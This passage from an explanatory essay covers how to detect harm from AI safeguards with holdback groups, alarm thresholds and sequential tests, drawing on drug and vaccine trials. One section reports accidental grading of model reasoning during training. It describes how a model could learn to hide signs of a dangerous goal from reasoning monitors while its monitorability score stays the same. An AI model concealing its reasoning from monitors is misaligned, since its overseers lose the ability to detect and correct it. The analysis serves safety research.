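|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, baseline known | 0 | 142,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 50% | 315,000 | 315,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 128,000 | 1.2 million | 64 | 116 |
| 1% | 107,000 | 10.6 million | 536 | 1,060 |

Even these figures are too low for a small holdback. A holdback of 107,000 conversations would have only about 11 bad outcomes, and an exact test on so few has about 72% power rather than 90%. A stricter formula gives 166,000 conversations held back and 16.4 million treated.

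A 1% holdback therefore makes sense only for a service with far more traffic than the example. Having people grade 10 million conversations would be too expensive, so either software must record the outcome automatically or people must grade a smaller sample. They can grade every held-back conversation and an equal-sized random sample of the rest, which brings the grading back to 315,000 conversations in each group.

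The developer should assign users, rather than single conversations, to groups. Someone whom the chatbot cuts off on Monday may hide their distress on Tuesday, and if Tuesday's conversation counted towards the holdback, the harm would appear in the wrong group. But several conversations with one person provide less information than the same number with different people, so the totals above are minimums.

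Smaller harms take far more data to detect. A 50% rise would require about 1 million conversations in each group, and a 20% rise about 5.8 million. All these figures also assume that the developer looks at the results only once.

### Too few events to show harm

Most trials are too small to answer this kind of question. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* (Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius, 2020) points out that researchers typically choose a trial's size to test whether a treatment works, so a statistical test for harm may lead them to declare a dangerous drug safe. DeMets and colleagues make the same point about underpowered trials.

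In the VIGOR trial, for example, Bombardier and colleagues reported that the difference in heart attacks was not significant among the 96% of patients who had no medical reason, such as an earlier heart attack, to take aspirin. With the three missing cases included, that group had 12 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 3.00 (confidence interval 0.91 to 12.78). A reader who took "not significant" to mean "no difference" would have dismissed a possible tripling of the risk.

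Sometimes a test turns up no bad outcomes at all. The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$. That chance falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the developer tried the safeguard in 1,000 conversations and saw no bad outcomes, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the baseline of 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 conversations and no bad outcomes, the rate could still be triple the baseline. A trial of 15,000 would be just enough to rule out a doubling, but a harmless safeguard would have only a 22% chance of passing, because bad outcomes would still occur at the baseline rate. When an outcome has a substantial baseline rate, relying on a trial with no bad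 outcomes is a poor plan, and the developer needs a control group.

### Errors by the graders

The example so far assumes perfect graders. Suppose instead that a grader wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. Every 10,000 conversations would then produce about 10 false flags, in addition to 1 correct flag without the safeguard or 2 with it. Total flags would rise by only 9%, from 11 to 12, and the developer would need about 2.4 million conversations in each group instead of 315,000. At 20,000 conversations a day across both groups, the comparison would take eight months.

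Missing real cases does less damage to a comparison of rare outcomes than false flags do. A grader that missed half of the bad outcomes but raised no false flags would only double the number needed, to 630,000 in each group. The developer should therefore focus on removing false flags, which is feasible here because the grader produces only about 20 a day and people can review each one.

These calculations assume that the grader makes the same errors in both groups. The distress safeguard ends conversations early, which leaves less text for a grader to misread. If that cut the false flags from 10 to 9 per 10,000, both groups would total 11 flags per 10,000, and the doubling would not show up however much data the developer collected. In VIGOR, the committees that judged stomach and heart events did not know which drug a patient had taken. A developer can do something similar by hiding the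 chatbot's final message from the graders and cutting every transcript at the first sign of distress, or by using graders who see only what happened to the user afterwards.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a case in which a company had no clean comparison. The case involves ordinary product changes to a coding tool, not safeguards. Anthropic made three changes within six weeks, and each made the tool worse for some users.

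| Change | Start | Fixed | Days | What the tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks less by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay |
| Claude discards old reasoning when a user returns after an hour; a bug repeats this at every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | No problem in code review, automated tests or staff use |
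| A new instruction limits the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No problem in several weeks of internal testing |

The changes affected different models and different parts of the traffic, and the first two overlapped for 12 days, so users saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

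The bug was hard to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the version that staff were testing behave differently from the public one, which hid the bug from them. The company found the harm from the length limit only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop.

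If Anthropic had kept a separate random group of users off each change, it could have attributed the complaints to the right change, provided that enough of those users left sessions idle. Such a group would have added less for the first change, because tests had already shown a small loss of intelligence and the company misjudged how much users would mind. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts, broader evaluations and "soak periods", a waiting time before wider release. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

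### Accidental grading of a model's reasoning

When developers score a model's reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) during training, the model can learn to hide what a monitor is meant to detect, as happened in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Losing the ability to monitor reasoning would be serious, because OpenAI has found that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs works much less well.

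In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally graded their models' reasoning. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI discovered its errors when it built a system to search for them in past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of training attempts.

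OpenAI then investigated whether its models had become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, describes the evidence. OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. Its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI had a real control for a smaller number of models. It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

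These comparisons could have detected a large loss of monitorability, but not a small or narrow one. Redwood Research estimates that graders with slightly different instructions may disagree about 3% of the time, so a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning would not stand out. The review describes a hypothetical model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. By the rule of three, someone would have to read at least 3,000 transcripts without finding such a remark to conclude that it had become rarer than 1 in 1,000. They would also need a similar number of transcripts from before the training to know that the model had ever made such remarks.

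OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any released model had. Various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change much. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties tested but notes that rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently.

The review mostly agrees with OpenAI. It says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused, and that there is a roughly 3% chance the training made the models suppress signs of dangerous goals. Both numbers are judgements. The review adds that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, because some of it, including the scale of the training, remains private.

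Outside critics disagree about how much Anthropic's error matters. It affected training on computer use, office work and some science and engineering problems. Some argue that scores on these tasks depend only on whether the model completed them. Others reply that graders for such tasks often penalise a stated intention to cheat as well. There is less doubt that reading a random sample of episodes could have caught the error earlier. A sample of 100 would almost certainly have included at least one affected episode, although the reader would have had to know what to look for. An earlier error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so a random sample would have needed about 30,000 episodes to have a good chance of including an affected one.

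### Harm confined to a subgroup

As with refusals, an average rate of bad outcomes can conceal harm to a minority. Suppose the distress safeguard halves the rate of bad outcomes for the 90% of users who write in English and doubles it for everyone else. The overall rate ratio is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.65$$

and the developer would announce a 35% reduction.

The harm is hard to detect even if the safeguard has no effect on the other 90% of users. The overall rate then rises only from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, and detecting that takes about 22 million conversations in each group. A developer who looked only at the affected tenth would need 315,000 of their conversations in each group, which means collecting 3.15 million from all users. In the example, that would take ten months instead of six years, but the developer has to know which tenth to look at.

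The PACK trial compared ketanserin, a drug for circulatory disease, with placebo in 3,899 patients. DeMets and colleagues describe how its monitoring board noticed a harmful trend among patients who also took diuretics that deplete potassium. In this subgroup, 35 patients died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo, while the other patients showed no such trend. The board stopped the trial for the subgroup and let the other patients continue.

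If ketanserin had no effect and equal numbers of these patients took each treatment, a split that uneven in either direction would occur about once in 150 trials. That is strong evidence if the subgroup was chosen in advance, but a board that had looked at ten subgroups would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one such split. The board acted anyway, which seems right because the outcome was death and the board could protect the affected patients without ending the whole trial. An AI developer can often do the same by switching off a safeguard for one language or age group.

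Language is an obvious subgroup to check. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a preprint, reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each one, ten AI agents with invented personalities lived in a closed facility under an authority figure who became increasingly coercive. Some agents had instructions to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. Fukui counted how often the agents retreated into private thoughts, used sexual language and spoke up to protect others, and combined the three counts into an index of "collective pathology".

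Giving more agents the instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (p = 0.038). Eight of the 16 languages showed the expected improvement, and the other eight showed no effect or a worsening.

This is a reason to test safeguards in several languages, but it is weak evidence that any real safeguard harms Japanese speakers. Fukui is the paper's only author. The index relies on keyword lists, so it can miss protective remarks that use unexpected words. Each combination of conditions had only 10 to 25 runs. Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract but lists registrations only for the last three, and the Japanese reversal comes from the first. When Fukui repeated the test on three model families, the reversal appeared in only one. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the agents received the instruction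 in English or in translation. An English instruction in the middle of a Japanese conversation might have odd effects for reasons unrelated to safety.

In practice, developers can choose a few subgroups before release, such as users of each main language, minors and users whom the safeguard treats differently, and make sure the holdback includes enough of each. Broader searches would have to find harm in other subgroups, and they require stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

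### The objection to withholding a safeguard

Holding back a safeguard leaves some people without a protection the developer believes in. If one of them is seriously harmed, the developer will have to explain why it withheld the helpline message. Few users will have knowingly agreed to take part.

Developers usually defend withholding a safeguard from some users on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether it protects people. Users in the holdback keep the product that everyone had the day before the release. Releasing the safeguard to everyone is also an experiment on users, but the developer learns much less from it. Medical researchers accept this reasoning under certain conditions. DeMets and colleagues say that a monitoring board is responsible both to the patients in a trial and to everyone else who might use the treatment, and that a trial should last no longer than necessary.

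In the example, withholding the safeguard from half of the users for 32 days leads to about 16 additional bad outcomes if the safeguard would have halved the rate. If the safeguard doubles the rate, the comparison limits the harm to about 32 extra bad outcomes, whereas an unnoticed doubling across all users would add 2 a day for as long as it lasted. Whether the comparison reduces bad outcomes on average depends on how likely each effect is and how long the harm would otherwise continue.

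| Chance it doubles the rate | Chance it halves the rate | Holdback saves people if the harm would otherwise last longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 87 days |
| 1% | 33% | 280 days |
| 1% | 99% | 800 days |

The calculation assumes that the comparison is always correct and that the developer acts on it at once. In the second row, the safeguard most likely has no effect. The developer in the example would take 120 days to notice and remove a harmful safeguard, so a holdback would be worthwhile in the first row but not in the other two. Harms that nobody looks for can last much longer, as the harm from the advice on infant sleep did. The objection is strongest when good evidence already shows that a safeguard works, or when a single failure could be catastrophic. In those cases, a developer should not withhold the safeguard.

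Often the developer can avoid the dilemma by comparing two versions of the safeguard. Both would give the helpline number, but only one would end the conversation. If, as assumed earlier, the number alone prevents a fifth of bad outcomes, the rates would be 0.8 in 10,000 with the number alone and 2 in 10,000 when the conversation is also ended. Detecting that difference requires about 204,000 conversations in each group, which would take 20 days instead of 32. The comparison would not show whether the number itself does any good, because no group goes without it, just as VIGOR could not settle what naproxen did because it had no placebo group.

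## Setting an alarm rule for repeated looks at the data

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the developer waits for all the data and then looks once. If a safeguard may be hurting people every day, waiting 32 days without looking is hard to defend. But every extra look increases the probability of a false alarm, so a rule that allows many looks needs a higher alarm threshold than a rule that allows one.

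### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

The daily and weekly rules in the first section each have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Using both raises the rate to about 9%. This is slightly less than the sum because an unlucky first day makes an unlucky week more likely, so some of the false alarms coincide.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out in 1969 how quickly the false-alarm rate grows with repeated tests of accumulating data at the 5% level. The University of Washington lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* reproduce the figures for evenly spaced looks and for the worst case, in which the looks share almost no data.

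| Looks | False-alarm rate, evenly spaced | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

Someone who kept testing at this level forever would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. (DeMets and colleagues print "nearly 19%" for five looks, which is the figure for ten.)

The simplest correction is to use a stricter significance threshold at every look. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that using a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks gives a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. He also stressed that the protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, but people worried about a safeguard seldom keep to a schedule.

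### Alpha spending

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial of the late 1970s exposed this problem. It gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo, and its monitoring board planned to look at the data seven times. The board stopped the trial at the sixth look, almost a year early, because the drug was saving lives. Critics then pointed out that the board's rule assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings, but the board had met by the calendar. Nobody knew what the rule would have required if the board had called an extra meeting. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes *alpha spending*, the solution DeMets and Lan had developed in response.

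Statisticians call the false-alarm rate that a test allows alpha. The designers treat alpha as a budget and choose a function that sets how much of it the test may have used by each information fraction, $t$, which is the number of events so far divided by the number planned. At each look, the analyst sets the alarm threshold so that the total probability of a false alarm up to that point equals the amount the function allows. The number and dates of the looks can then change, provided that nobody chooses them because of the results. DeMets and Lan report that someone who times the looks to raise the false-alarm rate as much as possible can double it under some functions, but can raise it only a little under the common ones.

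Two functions are especially common. One approximates a rule by O'Brien and Fleming and the other a rule by Pocock:

$$\alpha_{\text{OF}}(t) = 2 - 2\Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right) \qquad \alpha_{\text{P}}(t) = \alpha\ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)t\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 when $\alpha$ is 5%. Suppose the developer in the example plans to check the data once a week for four weeks and expects 56 bad outcomes in total over that period.

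| Week | Spent so far, O'Brien–Fleming type | Spent so far, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% |

In the first week, the alarm threshold is 31 bad outcomes under the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule and 23 under the Pocock-type rule. If the rate of bad outcomes doubled, the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule would detect it that week 31% of the time, and the Pocock-type rule 85% of the time. Each week of delay leads to 14 extra bad outcomes.

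Trial designers usually prefer the O'Brien–Fleming type because early patients may be unrepresentative, early counts are small, and the threshold at late looks stays close to that of a single test, so the trial needs few extra patients. In the University of Washington's example, a trial that needs 165 patients per group with one look needs 168 with four O'Brien–Fleming looks and 195 with four Pocock looks. Those reasons apply to claims of benefit. When everyone already uses a safeguard, extra data are easy to collect and delay can do a lot of harm, so it makes sense to assign more of the allowed false-alarm probability to early looks.

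### One-sided tests and looser boundaries for harm

The developer's weekly rule is a one-sided test for harm, because only a high count can trigger it. That is reasonable for an alarm, but relying only on a one-sided test for benefit is dangerous. If 28 bad outcomes occur in a week when 14 were expected, a test for benefit gives a p-value of 0.9997. An analyst would report "no significant benefit", just as they would for a safeguard that did nothing. Relying on this test has much the same effect as using the one-sided priors discussed earlier.

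A trial can test for benefit and harm separately and require a different strength of evidence for each. DeMets and colleagues think it is generally right to require less proof of harm than of benefit when comparing a new treatment with an established one, and regret that trials seldom make this a formal rule. MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in heart failure, had such a rule. Doctors already gave the drug after heart attacks but had avoided it in heart failure because they feared it might do harm.

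| Boundary in MERIT-HF | At early looks | At the planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 3.5 standard errors | 2.05 standard errors |
| Harm | 2.6 standard errors | 2.3 standard errors |

At the first look, results would cross the boundary for harm by chance alone in about 1 in 200 trials, about 20 times as often as they would cross the boundary for benefit. The looser boundary for harm did not prevent the trial from finding that the drug worked, as the results crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

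An AI developer usually has a stronger case for this asymmetry. It has already released the safeguard without proof of benefit, so requiring equally strong evidence of harm and of benefit would favor the safeguard without justification. However, the asymmetry also makes the developer more likely to suspend a safeguard that works.

### CAST

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, mentioned earlier, shows what a boundary for harm can and can't do. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats had about four times the usual risk of death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these heartbeats, so many doctors assumed they saved lives. Some thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo. When the results came out, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in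 *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

DeMets and Friedman describe the trial's design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators first gave each patient the drugs in turn until one suppressed at least 80% of the irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. They planned to enrol 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths with a one-sided test at the 5% level. They chose a one-sided test because showing harm was not the main objective, and because they thought a monitoring board would be unlikely to let a trial continue until harm had reached that level of proof.

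The board first met in March 1987, before enrolment began. It tightened the test for benefit to 2.5%, the standard a two-sided 5% test would have set, which cut the power to about 85%. It also recommended a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory because it wanted to remain free to use its judgement. But according to the University of Washington's account, the board only asked for a monitoring plan in 1987 and approved one in September 1988, just before it opened the first results. In both accounts, the board chose the boundary before it saw any deaths by group.

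Those first results listed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". The board had chosen to see only coded labels to stay objective, so it did not know which was the placebo. If the drugs had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 1,200 trials. But 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, and the board wanted to learn about long-term use. It decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was on the drugs. It kept the labels coded and planned to meet again in six months.

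The coordinating centre kept tallying the deaths every month. In late January 1989, it told the trial's sponsor that the difference had become more extreme. The board learned which group was which in a conference call on 2 March, and asked for checks on the treatment codes and a search for deaths that clinics had not yet reported. In April it met to review the completed data.

| | Placebo | Drugs | What the figures count |
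|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them | 3 | 19 | Sudden deaths, all three drugs |
| September 1988, after late reports | 10 | 22 | Sudden deaths, all three drugs |
| April 1989 | 9 | 33 | Sudden deaths, encainide and flecainide |
| Final | 26 | 63 | Deaths and cardiac arrests with resuscitation, encainide and flecainide |

In April, the combined results for all three drugs were 3.22 standard errors in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.97. The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. It let moricizine continue because few patients had taken it and its early results were slightly favourable.

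The September results had already crossed the boundary, at 3.43 standard errors against a limit of 3.22, but the board let the trial continue. It reconsidered because of the monthly tallies, not the boundary. By April the evidence was so strong that the investigators were probably right to think a board would stop without a formal test. A split at least as uneven as 33 to 9 would happen by chance about once in 3,700 trials.

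The boundary gave the board a standard that nobody could accuse it of inventing afterwards. Under the original design, no number of deaths could have counted as statistically significant harm. If the board had stopped two widely used drugs under that design, it would have had to defend an improvised threshold to doctors who believed in the drugs.

The September figures also show the risk of obeying a boundary automatically. Seven of the ten placebo deaths had not yet reached the database, compared with three of the 22 deaths on the drugs. With the late reports included, the result fell well short of the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened within months. But waiting also did harm, as the excess of sudden deaths and cardiac arrests on the three drugs grew from 12 in the corrected September figures to 22 in April. The board should probably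 have looked for the missing reports at once and met again within weeks. According to the University of Washington's notes, the coded labels caused part of the delay, because members who don't know which group is which fall back on what they already believe.

When the investigators redesigned the trial for moricizine, they used what they had learned and allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit. They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. The original trial had given everyone a drug during that period, so it had no comparison. The harm appeared in those two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo (p = 0.02 after adjusting for the repeated looks), and the board stopped the trial. Without the placebo group, those deaths would have looked like the ordinary deaths expected among very ill patients.

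### Wald's test

A board that meets twice a year can use a rule designed for a handful of looks, but a developer who receives outcome data daily would do better with one designed for continuous monitoring. The oldest rule of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio reaches an upper limit, which signals an effect, or a lower limit, which signals no effect.

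In the example, the likelihood ratio for a doubling is $2^n e^{-E}$, and raising the alarm when it reaches 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the counts match their true average, the log likelihood ratio grows by 0.386 per expected event. It reaches $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, after about 7.8 expected events, so the alarm sounds on day 4.

The limit of 20 works however often the developer looks, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Let $P_1$ be the probability of some set of counts if the safeguard doubles the rate, and $P_0$ the probability if it has no effect. The likelihood ratio is $P_1/P_0$. Its average when there is no effect is

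$$\sum P_0 \times \frac{P_1}{P_0} = \sum P_1 = 1$$

The average ratio for harmless safeguards is still at most 1 if the developer stops the first time the ratio reaches 20. If more than one in 20 harmless safeguards reached 20, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. So the probability that a harmless safeguard ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the monitoring never ends.

### A test tuned to the wrong size of harm

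Wald's test requires the developer to choose one size of harm to test for. If the true rate ratio is $r$ and the test is tuned to a doubling, the log likelihood ratio changes on average by

$$r\ln 2 - 1$$

for each expected event. This is positive only if $r$ is above $1/\ln 2$, or 1.44. If the safeguard raises the rate by less than 44%, the test drifts away from an alarm, and more data make the safeguard look safer.

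Suppose the true rise in bad outcomes is 20%. After 30 days, with 72 bad outcomes against 60 expected, the likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no effect is about 1 in 24,000. A developer could easily read this as overwhelming evidence of safety, but it means only that the data fit the no-effect hypothesis much better than a doubling. Wald's lower limit makes the mistake worse by ending the monitoring early. With a limit of about 0.1, which corresponds to a 10% chance of missing a doubling, monitoring would typically stop within a week with a finding of "no effect".

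Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that this problem arose for the team that built weekly monitoring for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the network of US health organisations described earlier. Tests tuned to a 20% rise and to a doubling gave opposite results for the same childhood vaccine. The team did not think a vaccine's apparent safety should depend on a number someone had picked beforehand.

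Tuning the test to a 50% rise instead of a doubling would cut the time to detect a true 50% rise from 38 days to about 14. If the rate has doubled, the lower setting delays the alarm by only about a day. But for rises below about 23%, the test statistic still moves away from the alarm threshold on average.

### CUSUM

Wald's test also assumes that the harm is present from the start. Suppose the distress safeguard is harmless for 60 days, and then an update to the underlying model makes users react much worse to the abrupt ending, which doubles the rate. By day 60, the log likelihood ratio has fallen to about −37, so it takes about 52 more days to reach 3.0.

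The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, removes this burden by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$S_{\text{today}} = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{\text{yesterday}} + n\ln 2 - E\bigr)$$

Here $n$ and $E$ are today's observed and expected numbers of events. Because the score resets, two months of good results can't delay the alarm. However, the resetting also means that a CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its users specify how often they can tolerate one. In the example, setting the alarm at a score of 5.9, the logarithm of 365, keeps false alarms to no more than one a year on average. It would catch a doubling about 8 days after the harm began, whenever that was.

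This trade-off seems worthwhile for AI safeguards because developers keep changing the underlying models. A CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling still misses increases below 44%, so developers have to choose the increase they want to detect as carefully as they would for Wald's test.

### maxSPRT and vaccine surveillance

Martin Kulldorff, who also developed TreeScan, solved the vaccine team's problem by estimating the size of the harm from the data. His maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, replaces the fixed ratio with the one that best fits the data so far, provided that ratio is above 1. The score is therefore the one TreeScan uses, $n\ln(n/E) - (n - E)$, and the test signals when the score reaches a critical value.

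Choosing the best-fitting ratio after seeing the data invalidates the argument for the limit of 20, because the average score without an effect is no longer 1. The critical value must therefore be calculated separately, and the user must state in advance when the monitoring will end. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculate exact values. With a limit of 100 expected events (50 days in the example) and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 3.95. A doubling then triggers a signal after 9.3 expected events on average, or about 5 days, and a 50% rise after 30, or 15 days. Planning for ten times as much data raises the critical value only to 4.32, so the developer can choose a distant end date.

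At these settings, a single bad outcome in the first five minutes would trigger an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring a minimum number of events before any alarm works better. Ruling out such early alarms allows a lower critical value for the rest of the period. With a minimum of six events, the average time to detect a doubling drops from 9.3 expected events to 8.7, and the power to detect a 50% rise increases slightly. They suggest a minimum of three to six events.

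For vaccines, as for safeguards, raising an alarm quickly is considered more important than keeping the monitoring period short, because a late alarm affects the whole population and not just a trial's participants.

The comparison group can be historical or concurrent. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) used both to monitor a meningococcal vaccine. In the concurrent comparison, two vaccinated adolescents and no controls had developed facial paralysis by week 12. A third vaccinated adolescent developed it in week 14, which raised the score to 2.08, still below the critical value of 2.89. A team checking only the raw counts each week might well have raised an alarm at that point, with three cases among the vaccinated and none among the controls. In week 16, a control developed facial paralysis and the score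 fell to 0.52. By week 44 it was zero.

The system has also found a real harm, from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox that came into use in the United States in 2005. The vaccine offered the same protection as the existing vaccines with one fewer injection. Weekly monitoring picked up extra seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Children who received the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of those who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed the result, health authorities recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combined one. The team knew to watch for seizures because earlier work had linked them to the measles vaccine.

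Repeated testing does not guarantee earlier detection. Lieu and colleagues applied the test retrospectively to data on a rotavirus vaccine that caused a bowel obstruction in some infants and that the manufacturer withdrew in 1999. The test would have signalled after 16 weeks, in May 1999, around the time voluntary reports were first attracting attention.

An alarm rule also can't correct a wrong baseline. When Davis's team tested its methods on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although trials had shown the opposite. Health plans had become better at recording seizures during those years, and the newer vaccine looked safer only after the team adjusted for that trend. For such reasons, *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following up a rapid signal with a larger, better-controlled study.

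### Mixtures and e-processes

The developer can also repair Wald's test by averaging the likelihood ratios for several sizes of harm, which keeps the simple limit of 20. Each ratio has an expected value of 1 when the safeguard has no effect, so their average does too, and the earlier argument still holds.

An *e-process* is a running score that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if there is no harm, whenever someone decides to stop. That decision can depend on anything seen so far, including the score itself. The developer can look hourly, stop early, or extend the monitoring because the results look worrying, and an alarm that goes off when the score reaches 20 still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This is a major advantage over maxSPRT, which needs an end date, and over alpha spending, which needs the timing of the looks to be independent of the results.

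The table shows the approximate average number of days until an alarm in the example. The mixture weights rises of 20%, 50% and 100% equally.

| Rule | True rise of 20% | True rise of 50% | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test tuned to 20% | 80 | 20 | 9 |
| Wald's test tuned to 50% | Usually never | 14 | 5 |
| Wald's test tuned to a doubling | Usually never | 38 | 4 |
| maxSPRT with a 50-day limit | Usually no alarm | 15 | 5 |
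| Mixture of all three sizes | 109 | 17 | 5 |

The mixture takes about a day longer than the best possible test to detect a doubling of harm, and a month longer to detect a 20% rise. However, it does not drift away from an alarm for any rise above about 10%, which makes it the best tradeoff in the table for most safeguards.

A rule sensitive enough to detect a 20% rise in harm can also raise a false alarm when the baseline is 20% too low. If a distressing news story caused a lasting 20% rise in the background rate, the mixture would eventually raise an alarm about a harmless safeguard, while the test tuned to a doubling would not.

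A holdback solves this problem. Suppose half of the users get the safeguard and the other half are the holdback. If the safeguard has no effect, each new bad outcome is equally likely to come from either group. If it doubles the rate, two-thirds of bad outcomes come from the group with the safeguard. Each bad outcome in that group multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4/3, and each one in the holdback multiplies it by 2/3. News stories and holidays affect both groups, so they don't bias the ratio, and the developer doesn't need to know the baseline rate. If the safeguard does double the rate, the ratio reaches 20 after about 53 bad outcomes on average. In the example that takes 18 days, versus 32 for the single-look comparison in the previous section. Some runs will take much longer than average, so the developer should still plan for a longer comparison.

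### Monitoring deployed software and models

Software companies already use such rules. In a canary test, a company sends a small share of traffic to a new version of its software and compares it with the old version running at the same time. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian describe tests they developed for Netflix, which let engineers watch the results continuously without raising the false-alarm rate. The tests compare whole distributions, not just averages, so they can detect a version that is much slower for a few users and normal for the rest. A fault in streaming software shows up in measurements that arrive constantly, which makes it far easier to detect than one bad outcome in 10,000 conversations.

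*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) applies similar methods to machine-learning models. A deployed model's inputs change constantly, mostly without doing damage, so a test that reacted to every change would be useless. The paper's method tracks the model's error rate, or another measure of risk, and calculates a *confidence sequence*, a range designed to contain the true value at every look simultaneously. It raises an alarm only when the lower end of the range for current risk exceeds the upper end of the range for the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. For a safeguard, the tolerance would be the amount of extra harm the developer is prepared to ignore. The method requires correct answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. The distress safeguard might not meet this condition, since a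 developer may never learn what happened to a user who left.

Work on language models has so far concentrated on what the models write. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2025), Richter, He and colleagues compare a model's outputs with those of an earlier version, using a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance. In case studies of toxic language and translation quality, the test needed only a few hundred examples to detect meaningful changes. A developer could run it after every update to check whether the chatbot had started ending more conversations. A few hundred examples would be too few to detect a change in a serious outcome that follows 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the test would not detect a worsening effect on users if the chatbot's message stayed the same.

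## Monitoring with Bayesian methods

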